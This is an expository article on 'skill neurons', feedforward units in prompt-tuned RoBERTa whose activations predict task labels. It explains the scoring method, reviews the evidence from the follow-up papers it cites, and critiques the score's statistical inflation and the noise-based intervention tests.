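# Skill neurons: feedforward neurons whose activations predict task labels in tuned transformers

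## Neurons, soft prompts and fine-tuning

A skill neuron is a unit in the feedforward part of a transformer language model whose output predicts the correct label in a classification task, once prompt tuning has adapted the model to that task. Prompt tuning trains a few extra input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*. They worked with RoBERTa-base, a small English model from Facebook AI, and found a neuron whose output tended to be high for positive film reviews and low for negative ones. Using only a threshold on its output, the best single neuron reached 91.6% accuracy, against 91.8% for the whole prompt-tuned model. Adding noise to the best-scoring neurons hurt performance much more than adding noise to random ones. These results are surprising because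 RoBERTa-base has 36,864 feedforward neurons and was trained to predict missing words, without sentiment labels. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, remark that one would expect a model's skills to be diffuse.

Before skill neurons were identified, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews. They found that thresholding one of its 4,096 units classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% using all of them. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, traced individual facts in BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, to about four feedforward neurons each. Setting those neurons to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29%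 on average. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that later work questions whether such interventions locate knowledge or act through something more diffuse.

### The feedforward neuron

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, the hidden state, which in RoBERTa-base is 768 numbers long. Every layer updates these vectors in two steps. Attention mixes in information from other positions in the text, and then a feedforward network works on each position separately. That network computes

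$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = f(xK^\top + b_1)V + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state at one position, written as a row. $K$ and $V$ are $3{,}072 \times 768$ matrices, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are vectors of length 3,072 and 768. The function $f$ acts on each number separately. In models of this family, it leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps negative ones to nearly zero.

Neuron number $i$ consists of row $i$ of $K$, entry $i$ of $b_1$ and row $i$ of $V$. (Wang and colleagues call $K_i$ and $V_i$ columns, but with matrices of this shape they have to be rows.) Its activation is

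$$a_i = f(x \cdot K_i + b_{1,i})$$

and the layer's output is a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i a_i V_i + b_2$$

$K_i$ is the direction in the hidden state that the neuron responds to, and the bias $b_{1,i}$ shifts the point at which it starts responding. The neuron then adds $V_i$, scaled by its activation, to the hidden state. The last term, $b_2$, is added regardless of any neuron's activation.

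The usual interpretation of this sum comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They treat each $K_i$ as a key that matches some pattern in the text and each $V_i$ as a value that makes certain next words more likely. The patterns they found were mostly shallow in the lower layers and more semantic in the upper ones. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, still uses the same decomposition.

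The base model in *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. Each neuron has 768 input weights, one bias and 768 output weights, or 1,537 parameters. Together, the neurons account for about 56.7 million of the model's 125 million parameters. Geva and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of a transformer's parameters are in its feedforward layers, which is true of RoBERTa-base if one counts only the parameters in its layers and not its large table of token vectors.

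A neuron's weights are the same for every input, but its activation is computed anew at each token position. The activation depends on $x$, and therefore on the computation in the layers below. Two models can have a neuron with identical weights and still get different activations from it on the same sentence because something earlier in the computation differs, and much of the dispute over skill neurons concerns this possibility.

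Some papers define "neuron" differently. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines it as a single dimension of the output of any component, so a layer of BERT-base has 768 neurons and an attention head has 64. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) counts 9,984 neurons in BERT-base, one for each of the 768 dimensions of the hidden state at 13 levels. A dimension of the hidden state has no key or value of its own, and every feedforward neuron in every layer can write to it. From here on, "neuron" means the feedforward unit.

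Durrani and colleagues needed about 400 of their 9,984 dimensions to tag parts of speech as accurately as with all of them, whereas a single skill neuron can predict sentiment. These counts are not directly comparable, because Durrani and colleagues counted dimensions rather than feedforward neurons. Their task was also harder, since part-of-speech tagging has dozens of possible labels and one threshold can separate only two.

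### Prompt tuning

Suppose the task is to decide whether "The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy" is favourable. RoBERTa's pre-training hid some of the tokens in a text, mostly by putting a special mask token in their place, and trained the model to recover them. Prompt tuning turns classification into the same exercise. In the set-up of Wang and colleagues the input starts with a mask token, continues with 127 soft prompt tokens and ends with the review. The model then does what it always does at a mask and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The experimenters look at two of these, the label words "Positive" and "Negative", and take the likelier one as the answer. Training maximises

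$$p(y \mid \text{mask}, p_1, \dots, p_{127}, x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

where $y$ is the correct label word, the $p$'s are the soft prompt tokens and the $x$'s are the tokens of the review.

A soft prompt token is a vector of 768 numbers that sits where a word's vector would normally go but doesn't correspond to any word. The vectors start out random, and training adjusts them by gradient descent while all the model's weights stay frozen. With 127 tokens, there are 127 × 768 = 97,536 trained numbers, less than 0.1% of the model's size.

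Wang and colleagues use neuron activations from the soft prompt positions. The soft prompt is identical for every review, but these activations still vary with the review because attention mixes information from it into the hidden states at those positions. This mixing begins before the first feedforward layer runs, and each further layer adds more. A neuron's predictivity is, roughly, how often its activation at one of these positions falls on the correct side of a threshold.

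Prompt tuning comes from Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), who wanted an efficient way to use one frozen model for many tasks. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, they found that on T5, a family of Google models, it did worse than full fine-tuning at small sizes and caught up at 11 billion parameters. RoBERTa-base is about ninety times smaller than that, and prompt tuning does worse there too. Wang and colleagues report 91.8% for the prompt-tuned model on SST-2 (sentiment), 85.7% on QNLI and 76.8% on MNLI (two tasks about pairs of sentences). On the same evaluation sets, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021), in *BitFit*, got 94.2%, 92.3% and 86.4% from full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base. So a neuron that does as well as "the model" matches the prompt-tuned model, which on MNLI scores 9.6 points below the fully fine-tuned one.

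### Which methods change the neurons

Three other ways of adapting a model come up in the evidence, and they differ in what they do to the neurons.

Adapter tuning inserts small new modules into the network. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019), each layer gets two, one after attention and one after the feedforward network. Each module reduces its input vector to a few dimensions, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result to full size and adds it to the input. At first the modules barely change their input, so training starts from the original model's behaviour. Training updates the modules, the normalization parameters and a final classifier, and leaves the original attention and feedforward weights frozen. On GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, adapter tuning of BERT-large averaged 80.0, compared with 80.4 for full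 fine-tuning, with 3.6% as many trained parameters.

BitFit trains only the model's bias terms and a classifier. Wang and colleagues group it with adapter tuning as a method that keeps neuron weights fixed. It does leave the vectors $K_i$ and $V_i$ unchanged, but it alters one number in each neuron, its entry in the bias term $b_1$. Ben-Zaken and colleagues found that these biases were among those that changed the most. When they trained only these biases and the classifier in BERT-base, which has the same dimensions as RoBERTa-base and therefore 36,864 neurons, accuracy on MNLI reached 79.9%. Training all the biases gave 81.4%, and training only a classifier on a fully frozen model gave 42.4%. Part of that gain would come from training almost any parameters, since training a random 0.09% of them gave 78.3%.

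Full fine-tuning updates everything, including $K$, $b_1$ and $V$.

| Method | What training changes | $K_i$ and $V_i$ | Neuron's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | Soft prompt vectors | Fixed | Fixed |
| Adapter tuning | Inserted modules, normalization parameters, classifier | Fixed | Fixed |
| BitFit | All bias terms, classifier | Fixed | Changes |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | Change | Change |

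The differences shown in the right-hand columns limit what an experiment can establish. If a neuron predicts sentiment after prompt tuning, its weights must date from pre-training, because prompt tuning leaves the model's weights frozen. The tuning may still have contributed by giving the neuron inputs on which it happens to separate the two labels. After full fine-tuning, a predictive neuron might date from pre-training, or the fine-tuning might have created it. Wang and colleagues study models with frozen weights. Panigrahi and colleagues study fully fine-tuned models and ask which of the changed weights one must copy into the pre-trained model to recover the skill, a procedure they call grafting.

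### Seven tasks, and what counts as a skill

The original study used seven English datasets, in three groups.

| Group | Dataset | What the model has to decide | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 53,879 | 872 |
| Sentiment | IMDB | Is a film review positive or negative? | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Sentiment | TweetEval | Is a tweet positive, negative or neutral? | 45,615 | 12,284 |
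| Natural language inference | MNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | 314,161 | 9,815 |
| Natural language inference | QNLI | Does a sentence contain the answer to a question? | 83,794 | 5,463 |
| Topic | AG News | Is a news article about business or sports? | 47,966 | 3,800 |
| Topic | DBpedia | Is an encyclopedia entry about a company or an athlete? | 63,899 | 9,999 |

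For topic classification, Wang and colleagues kept only two of AG News's four topics and two of DBpedia's fourteen, reasoning that different topics call for different skills. They chose the two labels that the datasets roughly have in common, so the two tasks are nearly the same. Both are also easy, with the prompt-tuned model scoring 98.8% and 99.7%. This similarity matters when interpreting the finding that the two tasks share their top neurons. The inference datasets have less in common. In MNLI the model judges how two statements relate, and in QNLI it judges whether a passage answers a question, though both require it to compare two pieces of text.

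Panigrahi and colleagues observe that recent papers equate a skill with the ability to perform one particular fine-tuning task, and the skill-neuron literature uses the word in this narrow sense. The skill for SST-2 is whatever allows a model to assign SST-2's labels correctly. That presumably includes some grasp of sentiment, but it could also include any quirk of the dataset that correlates with the labels, and a good score on SST-2 alone doesn't show how much the model relies on each.

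## Prediction: scoring each neuron against the task labels

Wang and colleagues treat each of RoBERTa-base's 36,864 feedforward neurons as a classifier that predicts the task label from the neuron's activation alone, and they measure its accuracy. They start with a prompt-tuned model and labelled training and validation examples, and for a two-label task they train nothing further.

### From activations to a ranking

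Take a task with labels 1 (positive) and 0 (negative), a neuron $\mathcal{N}$ and one soft prompt token $p_i$. Run the model on every training example, record the neuron's activation at that token, and average the results:

$$a_{\text{bsl}}(\mathcal{N}, p_i) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{train}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{train}}} a(\mathcal{N}, p_i, x)$$

This is the baseline activation. The labels play no part in it. The rule for a new example is to predict 1 if the activation exceeds the baseline and 0 otherwise, and the neuron's accuracy is the share of validation examples on which that rule gives the correct label:

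$$\text{Acc}(\mathcal{N}, p_i) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{dev}}|} \sum_{(x, y) \in D_{\text{dev}}} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[a(\mathcal{N}, p_i, x) > a_{\text{bsl}}(\mathcal{N}, p_i)] = y\,\big]$$

The inner bracket equals 1 when the activation is above the baseline. The outer one equals 1 when that prediction matches the label $y$.

Some neurons have high activations on negative reviews and low ones on positive reviews. Their accuracy falls well below 50%, yet they would be good classifiers with the rule reversed. Wang and colleagues compare them to inhibitory neurons in the brain and count both directions:

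$$\text{Pred}(\mathcal{N}, p_i) = \max\big(\text{Acc}(\mathcal{N}, p_i),\; 1 - \text{Acc}(\mathcal{N}, p_i)\big)$$

Predictivity therefore can't fall below 50%.

A tuned prompt has 127 tokens, so each neuron has 127 predictivities, and the method keeps only the highest. To avoid relying on one lucky prompt, Wang and colleagues tune five, $P_1$ to $P_5$, with different random starting vectors and data orders, and average the five maxima:

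$$\text{Pred}(\mathcal{N}) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{j=1}^{5} \max_{p \in P_j} \text{Pred}(\mathcal{N}, p)$$

The skill neurons are those that rank highest by this number among all the neurons. There is no fixed cut-off, and Wang and colleagues take the top 2% for one purpose and the top 20% for another.

For example, suppose neuron A has activations of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 on four training reviews, and neuron B has 0.0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Their baselines are 0.5 and 0.2. Their results on five validation reviews are as follows.

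| Review | Label | A's activation | A's prediction | B's activation | B's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Neuron A classifies four of the five reviews correctly, so it scores 80%. Neuron B classifies only review 3 correctly, which is 20%, but it also scores 80% because $\max(0.2, 0.8) = 0.8$. A threshold of 0.3 would have classified all five reviews correctly for neuron A, but the method fixes the threshold at the mean.

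Suppose there are two tuned prompts of two tokens each. Neuron A's accuracies are 80% and 40% on the first prompt and 60% and 60% on the second. Its maxima are 80% and 60%, which average 70%. Neuron B's accuracies are 20% and 60% on the first prompt and 40% and 100% on the second. Its maxima are 80% and 100%, which average 90%, so it ranks higher. Neuron B's first maximum comes from low activation on positive reviews, and its second comes from high activation on them. The formula allows both this direction and the best token to differ between prompts.

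Wang and colleagues found that predictivities on SST-2 were much lower when they counted only the positive direction instead of both. Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, repeated the scoring on RoBERTa-base and T5-base. They found that on QNLI the informative neurons predicted the label only in the reversed direction, so a search for neurons with high activations on label 1 would have missed them all.

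### Tasks with three labels

A single threshold can separate only two groups, but MNLI has three labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral), so Wang and colleagues split the task into two binary subtasks. In one, they look for neurons that distinguish entailment from contradiction, using only examples with those labels. In the other, they look for neurons that distinguish neutral examples from the other two classes combined. Both searches use the soft prompts tuned on the full three-label task. To get 100 skill neurons for MNLI, they take the top 50 from each subtask. They split TweetEval the same way, into positive against negative and neutral against the rest.

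Merging two of MNLI's three labels would ordinarily make one class twice as large as the other, so a neuron could score about 67% by staying on one side of its baseline for nearly every input. *Skill Neuron*, the code Wang and colleagues released with their paper, avoids this by balancing the classes in both MNLI subtasks.

For the final three-way score, they train a logistic regression on the activations of the best neuron from each of the two subtasks. This test is more generous than the baseline rule because the regression fits its own weights and thresholds. It seems a natural choice for MNLI, since the two activations form three visible clusters, one per label, when plotted against each other.

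### How the best neurons compare with the model

The table gives mean accuracy in percent over five trials, with the standard deviation.

| Task | Prompt-tuned model | Top neuron, or top two with logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 ± 0.5 | 91.6 ± 0.3 |
| IMDB | 91.6 ± 0.5 | 92.0 ± 0.3 |
| TweetEval | 70.0 ± 0.2 | 56.0 ± 3.2 |
| MNLI | 76.8 ± 1.8 | 74.7 ± 2.5 |
| QNLI | 85.7 ± 0.7 | 86.0 ± 0.4 |
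| AG News (two labels) | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 98.9 ± 0.1 |
| DBpedia (two labels) | 99.7 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.1 |

Skill neurons perform comparably to prompt tuning on six of the seven tasks, though Wang and colleagues conclude that they do so on all seven. On TweetEval, the neurons trail the model by 14 points. Random guessing among its three labels would give 33.3%, but a control experiment with randomly initialised models gave 48.3% in all five trials, which suggests a classifier that always predicts the most common label. Above that 48.3% baseline, the model gains 21.7 points and the two neurons gain 7.7, about a third as much.

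TweetEval and MNLI are the only tasks in the table with more than two labels, because Wang and colleagues reduced AG News and DBpedia to two topics each. The evidence that one or two neurons can do as well as the whole prompt-tuned model is therefore strong for binary tasks, but for three-way tasks it consists of one success and one failure. It is unknown whether two neurons could come close to the model on all fourteen DBpedia topics.

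Ackermann and Ohmer replicated the binary result using five 100-token prompts per dataset, on tasks that included paraphrase detection and ethical judgement. In RoBERTa, the best neurons' predictivities largely matched the model's accuracy. In T5, they matched it or fell slightly short, perhaps because the method can only score neurons in T5's encoder, the half of the model that reads the input and the soft prompt. Few neurons scored highly in either model.

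### Why the soft prompt positions matter

An alternative is to use a neuron's activations on the words of the review itself. A review has many tokens, so one has to combine their activations into a single number for classification, usually by taking the mean or the maximum. Wang and colleagues tried both on IMDB and found hardly any highly predictive neurons. They don't know why prompts work better and leave the question to later research.

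The maximum comes from Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020). *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* used it to look for units that detect concepts. The paper represented each concept by a set of sentences that contain it and a set that don't, took each unit's highest activation in each sentence, and ranked the units by how well this number separated the two sets. When the positive sentences contained a word in a particular sense and the negative sentences lacked the word, RoBERTa-large had a unit with an average precision above 0.90 (1 would be perfect) for almost all concepts. Results were much more mixed when both sets contained the word and only its meaning differed.

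The way each method summarizes a review may explain that pattern. The maximum works well when a single token determines the label, but sentiment seldom depends on one token. In "The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy", a neuron that responds to praise will have its maximum at "joy". It may well have a similar maximum in "The two leads are anything but a joy". The mean has the opposite weakness, because in a review of several hundred words the many neutral tokens dilute the few telling ones. At a soft prompt position, attention has already gathered information from the whole review, and tuning has adjusted the soft prompt so that this information helps to choose the label.

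Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) faced the same difficulty in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, where they trained classifiers on small numbers of neurons, sometimes just one. For a property of a whole passage, such as being in French, they suggest averaging activations over the passage, but warn that this gives a weaker result. For example, a neuron that responds only to French nouns and one that responds only to French verbs would both pass as detectors of French.

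The comparison on IMDB was not quite even, though, because Wang and colleagues' method scores each neuron at all 127 soft prompt tokens in a prompt and keeps the best score. Using the mean or maximum activation over the review gives each neuron only one score. When they averaged predictivity over the soft prompt tokens on SST-2 instead of taking the maximum, the scores dropped considerably, so part of the advantage must come from choosing the best token.

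### How much the maxima inflate the scores

The best of many noisy scores is too high on average. The method uses the same validation examples to choose between two directions, among 127 tokens and among 36,864 neurons. The prompts also depend on those examples, because Wang and colleagues stopped tuning when validation accuracy no longer rose.

One can estimate the effect from how well a useless neuron would score. If its activation is unrelated to the label and the two labels are equally common, its accuracy on $n$ examples varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.43 percentage points for SST-2's 13,470 validation examples. With 127 tokens and two directions, a neuron has 254 chances per prompt to score well, and the best of 254 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. Searching all the neurons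 on one prompt gives $36{,}864 \times 127 \times 2$, or about 9.4 million, chances, and the best of these would be about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean.

| Task | Validation examples | Standard deviation (points) | Typical score of one useless neuron | Best score among useless neurons | Reported top neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 13,470 | 0.43 | 51.2% | 52.3% | 91.6% |
| IMDB | 5,000 | 0.71 | 52.0% | 53.7% | 92.0% |
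| QNLI | 20,949 | 0.35 | 51.0% | 51.8% | 86.0% |

These estimates are somewhat high because activations at neighbouring tokens are similar, which leaves fewer independent chances than the calculation assumes, and because averaging over five prompts evens out lucky maxima. The control with randomly initialised models gives a similar floor of 52.8% for SST-2, and luck of this kind cannot produce a score near 90%.

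Choosing the best of 127 token positions could, however, account for the last few tenths of a point. If a position's true accuracy on SST-2 is 91%, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, and the highest measured accuracy among 127 equally good positions would be about 0.6 points too high. The same calculation for IMDB gives an overestimate of 1.0 points. The top neuron leads the model by only 0.4 points on IMDB and 0.3 on QNLI, which is too little to claim that a neuron beats the model it belongs to.

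The paper's definition of predictivity uses the validation set both to rank the neurons and to report their accuracy. Ranking them on one set of examples and reporting their accuracy on another removes the problem. *Skill Neuron* makes this easy because it saves every neuron's score at every soft prompt token separately for the validation and test sets.

### Do the neurons just detect words?

A neuron could score well on a sentiment task by responding to words such as "terrible". Wang and colleagues ran two checks to try to show that skill neurons do more than this.

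For the top neuron of each task, Wang and colleagues ranked words in two ways and listed the top and bottom of each ranking. One ranking measures how closely a word's input embedding aligns with the neuron's weights, and the other measures the average activation the word produces. For SST-2, the best-aligned words are fragments such as "AGES", "ITIES" and "UNCH", and the words with the highest average activations are "starters", "village" and "oster". The researchers conclude that the words do not convey sentiment.

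The bottom ends of the lists make that hard to accept. The ten words that align worst with the neuron's weights include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", which a critic might all use to describe a bad film. The ten with the lowest average activations include "repression", "illegal", "abusers" and "refuse". One would expect negative words at the low end, since this neuron's activation tends to be low on negative reviews. The lists also contain "guy" and "official", and a neuron that detected only negative words would presumably have fewer such exceptions. Still, the lists are compatible with a neuron that is partly sensitive to negative vocabulary.

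Comparing weights with words' input vectors is also a weak test for neurons in the upper layers. These neurons receive hidden states that many layers have already altered, and a word's input vector may bear little resemblance to them. In that case, the comparison would produce a list of meaningless fragments regardless of what the neuron responds to.

The other check concerns the label words. The prompt-tuned model answers by filling in "Positive" or "Negative", so a neuron might predict the label merely because it helps to produce one of those words. Wang and colleagues replaced the label words with five random choices from the vocabulary, tuned new prompts and ranked the neurons again. Spearman's correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.87 over all tasks.

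This correlation is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on particular output words. It is less informative about the highest-ranked neurons, because a correlation over tens of thousands of neurons depends mostly on those in the middle and could stay at 0.87 even if the top ten changed places with the next hundred. It also doesn't show whether the ranking depends on cues in the input. If positive reviews in a dataset happened to be longer, a neuron that tracked length would rank highly whatever the label words were.

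### Replacing the label with any measurement

Three of the original authors later extended the method to tasks without labels. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a decoder, which generates text from left to right. Each position in a decoder attends only to itself and earlier positions, unlike in RoBERTa. Soft prompt tokens placed before the input would therefore have the same activations for every input and could not predict anything, so Zhao and colleagues put them between the input and the answer.

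Neurons in these models also have a slightly different form. Each has two input weight vectors, $u_i$ and $w_i$, and its activation is a product:

$$a_i = (u_i \cdot h) \times \text{SiLU}(w_i \cdot h), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state. When $w_i \cdot h$ is strongly negative, the second factor is nearly zero, so the activation is generally nearly zero too. When $w_i \cdot h$ is large and positive, the activation can be large with either sign.

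The main change is in the score. Zhao and colleagues choose some number $m_j$ for each validation example $j$, which they call a helper metric. It can be a label, the model's loss on that example, or anything else one can compute from the input and the output. For each neuron and each soft prompt token they then calculate the Pearson correlation between the activations $a_j$ and the metric:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j (a_j - \bar{a})(m_j - \bar{m})}{\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (m_j - \bar{m})^2}}$$

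They take each neuron's maximum over the soft prompt tokens and keep the neurons with the largest absolute values. Finally, they read the examples on which a chosen neuron's activation is highest or lowest and try to find what those examples share.

They call this a strict generalization of the earlier method, since a metric of 0 for one class and 1 for the other gives the two-label case. The two scores still differ, because accuracy depends only on which side of the baseline each activation falls, while correlation also depends on how far away it is. In the toy example above, neurons A and B both score 80%, but their correlations with the label are 0.86 and −0.84. The new formula also takes the maximum over tokens before the absolute value. A neuron with a correlation of −0.9 at one token and 0.1 at the others would therefore score 0.1 and be missed, whereas Wang and colleagues' score would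 still detect it.

Zhao and colleagues ran three experiments on Alibaba's 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model, using 20 soft prompt tokens.

**Skill-Mix.** GPT-4 wrote question-and-answer pairs for this test, following an adapted version of a framework called Skill-Mix. Each pair called for either spatial reasoning or metaphor, and the metric was 1 for spatial reasoning and 0 for metaphor. The ten best neurons all had correlations of at least 0.83, and the best one's activations fell into clearly different ranges for the two skills. But the two kinds of question also differ in vocabulary and subject, so a neuron could separate them by topic alone. The metric also records only which kind of question GPT-4 was asked to write, not whether the reasoning is correct. One published example asks where a ball is if it is to the right of a box and the box is on a table, and answers that the ball is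 to the right of the table, which doesn't follow.

**HANS** is a dataset of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts in natural language inference. One shortcut is lexical overlap, the assumption that a sentence entails any other sentence made up of its words. This assumption fails for "The judge thanked the clerk" and "The clerk thanked the judge". The metric was whether a pair targeted lexical overlap or one of the other shortcuts. The tenth-best neuron had a correlation of 0.43, so the metric accounts for about 18% of the variation in its activation, compared with 69% for a correlation of 0.83. The top neuron's activations also differed between the other shortcuts, a distinction the search had not used. Since the metric describes how the sentence pair was built, a correlation with it doesn't show that the model took the shortcut.

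**Arithmetic.** The metric here was the model's loss on multiple-choice problems from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and no one labelled the problems by skill. The ten problems on which the selected neuron's activation was lowest were all multiplications in which the last digit alone identified the correct choice. For example, 56,510 × 52,373 must end in 0, because 0 × 3 = 0, and 2,959,598,230 was the only choice that did. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the problems by whether this trick works, the neuron's activations differed clearly between the groups. The threshold for the top ten neurons was 0.93, the highest of the three experiments.

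The arithmetic result is the most interesting because the method found a pattern that nobody had specified in advance. But the neuron may simply reflect how easy a problem is for the model, since the search selected it because its activation follows the loss. If last-digit problems are easy, any neuron that tracks ease will separate them from the rest, even if it has nothing to do with last digits. Comparing easy last-digit problems with other easy problems would help show whether the neuron tracks last digits or ease.

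In the abstract, Zhao and colleagues describe neurons that "drive known skills". They make a weaker claim in the limitations section, where they say that the method finds correlations and leave it to future work to test whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour.

### Predicting the label and being used by the model

High predictivity means that, on examples like those in the validation set, a single neuron's activation contains information about the label that a simple threshold can extract.

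A neuron can predict the label without having computed it. Ackermann and Ohmer found that the most predictive neurons tend to be in the upper layers. By that stage the model may have done much of the work of judging a review, and the neuron may only reflect the result. This would also make it less surprising that one neuron can match the whole model's accuracy.

The model also may not use a neuron that predicts the task labels. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) examined this in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, where "neuron" means a dimension of the hidden state. They used three methods, across nine languages, to rank the dimensions of a multilingual BERT model by how much information they carried about grammatical properties such as number and gender. They then altered the top-ranked dimensions to see which ones the model relied on. The dimensions that encoded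 a property partly overlapped with those the model used.

One of Antverg and Belinkov's findings is mildly encouraging for skill neurons. Two of their rankings came from trained classifiers, and the third compared a dimension's average value for each label. Comparing averages was not the best way to pick informative dimensions, but it was the best way to pick ones that the model used. Predictivity is more like this ranking than the other two because it is also computed directly from the activations, without a trained classifier. It also avoids another problem they identified, that a strong classifier can get good results from a poor ranking, though the logistic regressions for MNLI and TweetEval are open to that objection.

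More recent evidence is less favourable. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied how five language models copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*. Their "neurons" are single dimensions of an attention head's output. They ranked these by how much information each carried about whether the prompt called for such copying, and separately by how much the model's performance fell when they set each one to zero. The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of the five models.

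Even the top neuron in the model where the rankings agreed was unreliable. Kadir and colleagues measured each detector by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. That neuron had an AUC of 1.000 on held-out examples from the original source but 0.535 on records from an independent one. In three of the other models, the single-neuron detector did worse than chance on the new records, while detectors built from whole attention heads stayed at 0.971 or above in all five models. Wang and colleagues scored all their top neurons on validation examples from the same dataset as the training examples. Kadir and colleagues studied a different part of the network and a different task, but their results show that a neuron can score perfectly on such examples and near chance on data from another source.

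Many neurons may also carry the same information, in which case the best one is only one of many that predict the label. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, found that fewer than 1% of the 9,216 hidden-state dimensions they examined were enough to tell AI-written from human text with 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy, depending on which model had written it. When they replaced those dimensions with their average values, a classifier trained on all 9,216 lost little accuracy, because the remaining dimensions contained much the same signal. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which predicts factual errors from feedforward neurons, reports that a few hundred randomly chosen neurons can recover much of what the best ones provide. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* cautions that when neurons are correlated, the set selected for prediction may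 not be unique.

It is also unclear which feature a predictive neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a search for neurons that respond to politicians. If the comparison texts contain no politics, the search may return a neuron for politics in general, and if they contain few people, it may return a neuron for people. Similarly, a neuron could rank highly on SST-2 by responding to any quirk of the dataset that correlates with the labels.

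Prediction is a good starting point because it takes relatively little computation. The model computes all 36,864 activations every time it reads a review, so for SST-2, one pass through the 53,879 training examples and one through the 13,470 validation examples are enough to score every neuron on a given prompt. Disturbing each neuron separately and measuring the damage on the validation set would take about 500 million runs of the model. Wang and colleagues considered ranking the neurons that way but rejected it because it would take too much computation. They instead ranked the neurons by predictivity, then disturbed them in groups, starting from the top.

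## Intervention: disturbing the top-ranked neurons

To test whether a prompt-tuned model uses its skill neurons, Wang and colleagues disturbed them while the model ran and measured how far its accuracy fell.

### The noise test

The researchers added random noise to the activations of the most predictive neurons, then worked down the ranking, disturbing more neurons each time. They plotted accuracy against the share of neurons disturbed and, for comparison, did the same with neurons disturbed in random order. The noise came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and they ran five trials.

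On TweetEval, accuracy fell much further when Wang and colleagues disturbed the top skill neurons than when they disturbed random ones. The other six tasks showed the same pattern. TweetEval's two best neurons predict the label much less accurately than the model does, but the ranking can evidently still pick out neurons that the model depends on. Wang and colleagues also ran the test on models tuned with adapters and with BitFit, which bears on where the neurons come from.

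The curves show the effect of disturbing large groups of neurons. One percent of RoBERTa-base's feedforward neurons is 369, and a drop in performance from disturbing hundreds of neurons doesn't show that the model depends on the top-ranked one.

The amount of damage also depends on things other than predictivity. If $S$ is the set of disturbed neurons in a layer and $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise added to neuron $i$, the layer's output changes by

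$$\Delta = \sum_{i \in S} \varepsilon_i V_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta\|^2 = 0.01 \sum_{i \in S} \|V_i\|^2$$

where 0.01 is the variance of the noise. A neuron with a long output vector $V_i$ therefore disturbs the hidden state more than one with a short vector. If predictive neurons happened to have longer output vectors than average, adding noise to them could do more damage than adding it to random ones, even if the model ignored what their activations reveal about the label.

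The noise also doesn't erase that information equally in all neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.9 on positive reviews and 0.1 on negative ones, with a baseline of 0.5. Noise would have to exceed four standard deviations to push the activation across the baseline, which almost never happens. If the activations were instead 0.05 and −0.05, with a baseline of 0, the same noise would push them across it 31% of the time.

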